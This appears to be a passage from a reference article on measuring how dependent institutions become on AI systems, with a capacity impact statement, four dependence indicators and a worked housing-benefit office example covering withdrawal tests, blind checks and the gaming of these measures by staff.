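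Blind checking can't find a mistake that the reviewer makes too. If Robodebt's managers had asked officers to recalculate a sample of debts by averaging people's annual income, the officers would have agreed with the system almost every time. To find the error, they would have needed to start from the law and each person's payslips.

### The capacity impact statement

The other three methods need an existing system to test. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, proposes a *capacity impact statement*, which an institution can write before it introduces a system. Its central question is "what will people stop learning if this system works?" Yao illustrates the statement's five entries with a university course in which students use AI to write research essays.

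| Entry | The research essay |
|---|---|
| What is changing, and who is responsible | AI can search for sources, summarise them and write the draft |
| What ability the old practice developed or demonstrated | Judging whether a source is reliable and relevant |
| Who needs that ability or relies on it | Students need it, and teachers need evidence of it before they award a grade |
| How people will still use it, and what will show that they do | Students justify their main sources, check an AI claim against its original source, and answer an objection they have not seen before |
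| What will trigger a review | Essays improve, but students repeatedly can't defend their choice of sources |

A statement like this could take an afternoon to write. Yao suggests adding it to existing procedures, such as those for buying software, and keeping it brief when little is at stake.

The statement's weakness is that it records opinions, so a department could write a persuasive one without knowing whether its staff can still do the work, just as a bank can write an exit plan that nobody has tried. Yao presents it as a record of an institution's reasoning, not a validated scale, and the paper doesn't test it. The last entry is probably the most useful, because people agree on what would count as a warning before they have any reason to explain it away.

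### Four indicators for a benefits office

These methods can supply four indicators of dependence. The set is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it.

- *Fallback capacity*, as defined earlier, is what a withdrawal test measures.
- *Time to exit* is how long the institution would need before it could do all its normal work without the present system, either by hand or with a replacement.
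- *Share of outputs independently checked* counts only cases that a person decided before seeing the system's answer.
- *Hours of unaided practice* is the time each person spends per month doing the task without the system.

Time to exit is the hardest to estimate because it is easy to leave something out. Tran (2026) explains in *Who Can Change Course?* that an organisation changing its cloud supplier may have to rewrite programs, move large amounts of data, replace its login and monitoring services, rebuild any AI models it has customised and retrain its staff. Tran also found that published national indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank leave the practical ability to exit largely unmeasured.

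Suppose the invented office from the beginning pays housing benefit. It receives 1,000 claims a day, and ten of its 50 officers remain. The manager believes each of them could still decide 20 claims a day by hand. She runs a withdrawal test in which every officer spends one day deciding randomly chosen claims without the software. Together they finish 150 claims, of which 120 meet the standard. That is an average of 12 acceptable decisions per officer, and the office's fallback capacity is 12% of its daily claims.

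| Indicator | What the manager believed | What she found |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback capacity | 20% | 12% |
| Time to exit | never estimated | at least six months |
| Outputs independently checked | 100%, because officers sign every file | 0%, because they see the software's answer first |
| Unaided practice per officer | never recorded | none |

The office needs six months to recruit and train more officers. It would need 84 officers to replace the software if each made 12 good decisions a day, but fewer if they regained their old speed.

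The manager then starts blind checks of 300 claims a month. Each officer finishes 15 claims a day by hand, so the checks take 20 officer-days a month, or two days per officer. Each officer now gets about 15 hours of practice a month, and the office independently checks about 1.4% of its decisions.

If the software gets 1% of claims wrong and the officers still get 20% wrong, she can expect about three software errors and 60 human ones in the monthly sample. Somebody has to review these disagreements, which might take another four days. The checks would therefore need a little more than one extra officer, or about 3% of the 40 posts the office saved by automating.

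Nobody knows whether 15 hours of practice a month is enough, and the simulation that favoured doing 20% of tasks without AI can't show whether it is. The manager can repeat the withdrawal test after six months to see whether the officers have improved. But even if practice gets all ten back to 20 claims a day, fallback capacity will be only 20%, and she will need more officers to raise it further.

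### Harm to the people served

A test can hurt the people the institution is supposed to help. Thirty of the decisions that the officers made by hand did not meet the standard, and some of those mistakes could have left a family without money for rent. An office can prevent this fairly easily if the manager compares the officers' decisions with the software's before anyone sends a letter, and has a colleague settle the differences.

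Hospitals have less room for error, because nobody can undo a dangerous delay in giving a drug. They can limit the risk by running a drill on one ward, with extra staff present and someone authorised to stop it. Where a tool clearly saves lives, they can test doctors on old scans whose results are known.

These safer tests are also less realistic. In the Halldale article, the aviation consultant Sunjoo Advani calls simulator training "very forgiving" because it leaves out real weather, fatigue and surprise. A hospital still needs some practice under normal working conditions, but it needs a stronger reason to hold a drill that could do more harm.

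### Gaming the measures

Managers who want a good result can choose their best staff for a withdrawal test, give them easy cases or tell them the date in advance, so someone outside the team should choose the people and the cases. Practice hours are easier to fake. A pilot can log an hour of manual flying while following the flight director's steering cues, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument skills sharp. The FAA's advice against quotas also makes sense because people who must reach a number will look for the easiest way to reach it.

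Punishing poor results can also stop people from practising. Airlines monitor flight data to improve safety, but some pilots responded by leaving the autopilot on. IATA therefore recommends that airlines use the data to monitor manual flying without punishing pilots. An office should likewise not punish officers for low scores on its first withdrawal test, because officers who expect to lose their jobs over a low score will find ways to avoid being tested.

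### Skills that nobody needs any more

Few people can use logarithm tables, and organisations have little reason to make office workers practise. Yao accepts that preserving old skills can waste people's time and exclude disabled people who could do the job well with AI. The case for preserving an ability is strongest when the work has serious consequences, people treat the result as evidence of human judgement, and those affected need a way to question it or have it changed. A housing benefit decision meets all three conditions. The officer needs to know how to weigh a claimant's evidence, but could safely leave the arithmetic to a calculator.

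Casner's study shows why it can be hard to tell which skills are obsolete. Nearly all the pilots in the study could still operate the radio beacon equipment, though an airline might reasonably decide that its pilots no longer need to navigate by beacon. The worst mistakes in the study came from pilots losing track of where they were and what they had to do next, and a pilot needs to know both whatever equipment is on board.

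### Knowing and not acting

An institution may measure its dependence carefully and then do nothing about it. Aviation regulators have known about the loss of manual skills for years, yet airlines still differ widely in how much practice they allow. Airlines have an understandable reason to wait, because a hard landing during practice would cause trouble immediately, while the loss of skill might not matter for years. The benefits office has a similar reason, since hiring more officers would cost money now.

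Before the test, the manager could get the finance department to agree to fund five more officers if fallback capacity is below 15%. She would then have a claim on the money when the result was 12%. The finance department could still refuse, but it would have to break the agreement and accept that 850 claims a day would go undecided if the software failed.
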